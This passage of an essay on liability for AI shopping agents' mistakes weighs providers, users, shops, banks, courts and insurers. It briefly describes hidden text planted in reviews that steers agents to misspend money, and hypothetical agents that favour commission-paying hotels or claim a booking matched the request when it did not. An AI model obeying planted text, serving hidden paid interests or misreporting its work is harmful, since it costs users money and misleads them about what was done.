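The provider should pay if the agent could detect that the request had two reasonable meanings and that a wrong guess would be expensive. Shimizu and colleagues found that models often record this kind of ambiguity and buy anyway. The user should pay if the problem depended on information the agent couldn't get, such as whether a grandmother can manage a bus ride.

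If an attacker plants a hidden instruction that makes the agent misspend the user's money, the attacker should pay, but may be impossible to find. The user can do very little about text that humans can't see. The provider can train the agent against such attacks, add a monitor and limit the payment token. A shop can also remove hidden text from its product reviews. The provider should therefore refund the user, then recover the money from the shop if the shop planted the text or left it up after a warning.

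Who should pay for the checked bags depends on what the airline's agent disclosed. An airline can easily state that a new offer doesn't include them, so it should pay if it hid the change. If its agent said so plainly and the user's agent accepted anyway, the provider of the user's agent is responsible for the mistake.

### Why not the shop, the bank or a shared fund?

Shops can reduce the damage from an agent's mistake by accepting returns. Airlines that sell tickets in the US must generally either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or let customers cancel free within 24 hours, if they book at least a week before the flight. An agent provider could use that time to run another check and remind the user to review the dates. But a shop that correctly filled the order it received can't see that the agent misunderstood the user. If it had to cover the loss anyway, it would raise prices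 for everyone or block agents.

There are good reasons to make the bank that issued the card bear the loss. Banks invested heavily in detecting fraud partly because the law made them cover much of the loss. They can also spread losses over many customers, and they already handle disputes. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* warns that leaving customers unprotected could damage banks' reputations.

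But a bank can't tell from a merchant's name and an amount that an agent booked the wrong weekend. If it were liable for such errors, it could block agents altogether. JPMorgan Chase has already blocked outside agents that use customers' logins, according to The Korea Daily. An issuer could choose to cover these errors, as American Express has promised to do, but making every issuer pay would put the cost on companies with little power to prevent them.

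A shared fund, paid for by agent providers, banks and perhaps shops, could refund people quickly without a long dispute over fault. It particularly suits losses caused by planted text, because nobody may ever find the attacker. But a careless provider could leave the others to pay for its mistakes. To prevent that, the fund would have to charge each provider according to its record, which requires almost the same investigation that the fund was meant to avoid.

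The UK's scheme for bank transfer fraud is a useful compromise. It normally splits the cost of a refund equally between the sender's bank and the recipient's bank, so both have a reason to stop fraud. Banks can deduct up to £100 from most refunds, which gives customers some reason to be careful.

### What the chip-card shift can teach

Wagman points to the card industry as a precedent. In the US, when a criminal copied a card's magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop, the card issuer normally bore the loss. In October 2015 the card networks changed the rule for most shops. If the real card had a chip but the shop could only read the stripe, the shop's bank bore the loss and usually passed it on to the shop. If the issuer hadn't provided a chip, the issuer still paid.

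The change gave shops a strong reason to buy new terminals. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than 70% at shops that had upgraded. Some of the fraud moved online, where a chip doesn't help. The change also hurt some small retailers, who sued the card networks because they had bought chip terminals but were still waiting for the certification they needed to use them.

The comparison with agents fails in three ways. Payment data includes a yes-or-no record of whether a terminal read a chip, but it can't show whether a hotel is close enough to the beach. Chips make cards much harder to copy, while no single device would stop an agent from misreading a request. The card networks had agreements with the banks on both sides, whereas an agent that types card details into a browser may have no agreement with the network.

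A network could still copy the part that worked by basing the rule on records. If an agent's order arrived without a signed record of the user's request, the provider would bear any disputed loss. Otherwise, the record would help decide who pays. A computer can check whether a record exists almost as easily as it can check for a chip. The network could issue agent tokens only to providers that accepted this rule.

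The agent might still leave something out of the record, such as the ban on meat in the grocery example. So the provider should also have to keep the original conversation, and should lose the dispute if it can't produce it.

Wagman doubts that private standards can settle who pays, because every company involved would prefer that someone else bear the loss. The chip-card liability shift is a partial counterexample, since the card networks imposed it on banks and shops. But the networks had less reason to protect consumers, who were already safe from most counterfeit losses. With agents, companies may find it easiest to leave the loss with the user.

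### Could a court make the provider pay?

US law doesn't treat software as a legal person, so an AI agent can't pay for its own mistakes. The law firm Gamma Law explains in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) that a court has to find a user, developer or other legal party responsible.

Agency law offers the most natural answer. A human travel agent who ignores a client's clear instructions can owe the client for the resulting loss, even if the client still has to pay the airline. Applying the same rule to AI agents would protect the innocent airline and let the user recover the money from the provider. The difficulty is proving that the provider took on a travel agent's duties and didn't merely supply a tool.

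PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask who authorised the agent's conduct. It cites a case in which a court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday on the theory that its screening software acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The case shows that a software company may be directly liable, but it involved harm to outsiders, not a bad purchase for the company's own customer.

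**Product liability** law usually doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of flights an agent booked for the wrong weekend. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product but covers only injuries, damage to property and the loss of personal data. An agent's provider could therefore be liable under the directive if the agent bought a sauce containing nuts that made someone with an allergy ill. US product liability law usually excludes purely financial losses too.

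Another gap in negligence law is harm that occurs despite reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if such care can't remove the risk that agents harm third parties. Users face the same problem. If a provider took every reasonable step to resist planted text and one attack still worked, the provider might not have been negligent, and the user would bear the loss.

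**New statutes** so far do little for a user whose agent makes a bad purchase. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself, but the user still has to show why the provider should pay. The US SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That might help a gym customer who lost a place because of somebody else's agent, but probably not the agent's own user, who isn't a third party.

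A simpler law would require agent providers to follow users' instructions with reasonable care and would cancel any contract term that removes this duty. Under a similar rule in UK consumer law, a business that provides services has to use reasonable care and skill and can't exclude that duty altogether. For losses caused by planted text, which reasonable care may not prevent, lawmakers could add a fixed refund regardless of fault.

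### Whose side is the agent on?

A refund rule works only if the user notices a loss. Suppose the agent chose the distant hotel because the hotel paid the provider a commission. The user might think the agent had simply made a poor choice. Wagman therefore proposes a duty of loyalty, like the duties financial regulators place on brokers and advisers. Providers would have to serve the user's interests, disclose paid influence and let outsiders check that they had done so.

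Meta's plan to take a share of Muse's transactions could create a similar conflict. The banks behind the September principles think consumers are unsure whether agents are on their side, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). Banks have reasons to encourage that doubt, since they compete with AI companies for customers' trust.

Disclosure alone would be weak, because people hand shopping to an agent partly to avoid reading such notices. A regulator could instead test the agent in a mock shop like the one Allouah and colleagues built. The regulator would randomly change which hotels pay commission while keeping their prices, locations and reviews the same. If the agent picked hotels more often when they paid commission, the regulator would have evidence of bias, which no single customer could collect, and could make the provider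 hand over the commissions.

Loyalty doesn't replace care, though. An agent with no conflict of interest can still book the wrong weekend.

### What each rule encourages

Whoever pays will change how they behave. The table shows the likely effects if one party bore the whole loss.

| Who pays | Early release | Approval requests | Users' care with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Provider has little financial reason to wait | Provider asks mainly to keep customers happy | Strong reason to be careful |
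| Agent provider | Provider waits until mistakes are affordable | Provider may ask too often | Weaker, unless the user bears a small part |
| Merchant | Provider has little reason to wait | Shops demand extra checks or block agents | Weaker |
| Issuer | Provider has little reason to wait | Banks demand extra checks or block agents | Weaker |
| Fund with equal contributions | Careful providers pay for careless ones | Little effect | Weaker |

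Suppose a provider earns 20 cents from each order, while mistakes cost users 30 cents an order on average. If users pay for the mistakes, the provider profits by releasing the agent now. If the provider pays, it loses an average of 10 cents an order until it cuts the losses by a third or raises its price. To demand a discount for a risky agent, users would need to know its error rate, which providers don't publish.

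Making the provider pay for an agent's mistakes doesn't have to delay a useful agent. If each order saves the user a dollar's worth of time, the provider could charge 15 cents more per order, cover the cost of mistakes and still make a profit, and the user would still benefit. The rule mainly delays agents whose mistakes cost more than people would pay for the help.

Approving a purchase should not always make the user bear the loss. If it did, the provider could protect itself by asking users to approve everything, which would tire them out. Approval is also poor evidence that someone wanted a purchase, as Yan's study showed.

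A user's approval should shift the loss to the user only if the screen showed the mistake clearly. "Depart June 12, not June 19 as you requested" would be enough, but listing June 12 in small print below six other details would not, especially if the agent reported in its summary that the booking matched the request.

### Would provider liability make agents too expensive?

For small purchases, the extra cost should be modest. The release plan described earlier allowed average unrecovered losses of 9 cents an order. At that rate, a user who places 12 orders a month would cost the provider $1.08 in refunds. Even if dishonest claims and paperwork tripled that to $3.24, the cost would be noticeable on a $20 subscription but unlikely to put the provider out of business.

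The provider of a free agent has less room to cover losses. Flights are much more expensive to cover because a 1% chance of an $1,800 mistake adds an average of $18 to each booking. The provider could reduce that to $1.80 with the check described above, charge a booking fee, or leave flights to the user. Cheap agents might therefore buy only returnable goods and groceries under $50, for example. That would be a loss for people who were happy to take the risk, but they already bear the cost of mistakes, and most of it falls on an unlucky few.

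A limit on what providers owe for each purchase would help small providers. It could match the agent's spending cap, so a provider whose agent can spend only $50 would never owe more than $50 for an order, except for injuries or stolen data. Users could bear the first $5 of each loss, which would discourage trivial claims. But a provider could then ignore frequent $3 mistakes. At a 2% error rate, these would cost users $60,000 over a million orders, so a regulator should also be able to act on the total.

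Insurance could cover the larger losses. Wagman argues that once a rule makes clear who bears a risk, insurers can price it. A small provider could then pay a steady premium instead of having to cover a month of expensive mistakes itself. An insurer would probably ask for error rates, spending caps and test results, and charge more if the provider couldn't supply them.

Insurers can easily spread the cost of independent mistakes, but one faulty update could make thousands of agents book the wrong weekend on the same day. To cover such losses, insurers would need a limit on total claims or large reserves, and they might cover an updated model only after new tests. If users buy the policy, as they buy travel insurance, they get their money back but the provider has no new reason to improve. The provider would have a reason if it bought the policy itself and paid a premium that rose with its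 error rate.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when people run free software themselves. An OpenClaw user chooses the model, the add-ons and the accounts the agent can reach, so it makes sense for that user to bear most of the losses from the agent's mistakes. Charging volunteer developers for every bad order could stop them from sharing their work. A company that runs a ready-made version for customers has much more control and should have the same duties as any other agent provider, even if it charges nothing.
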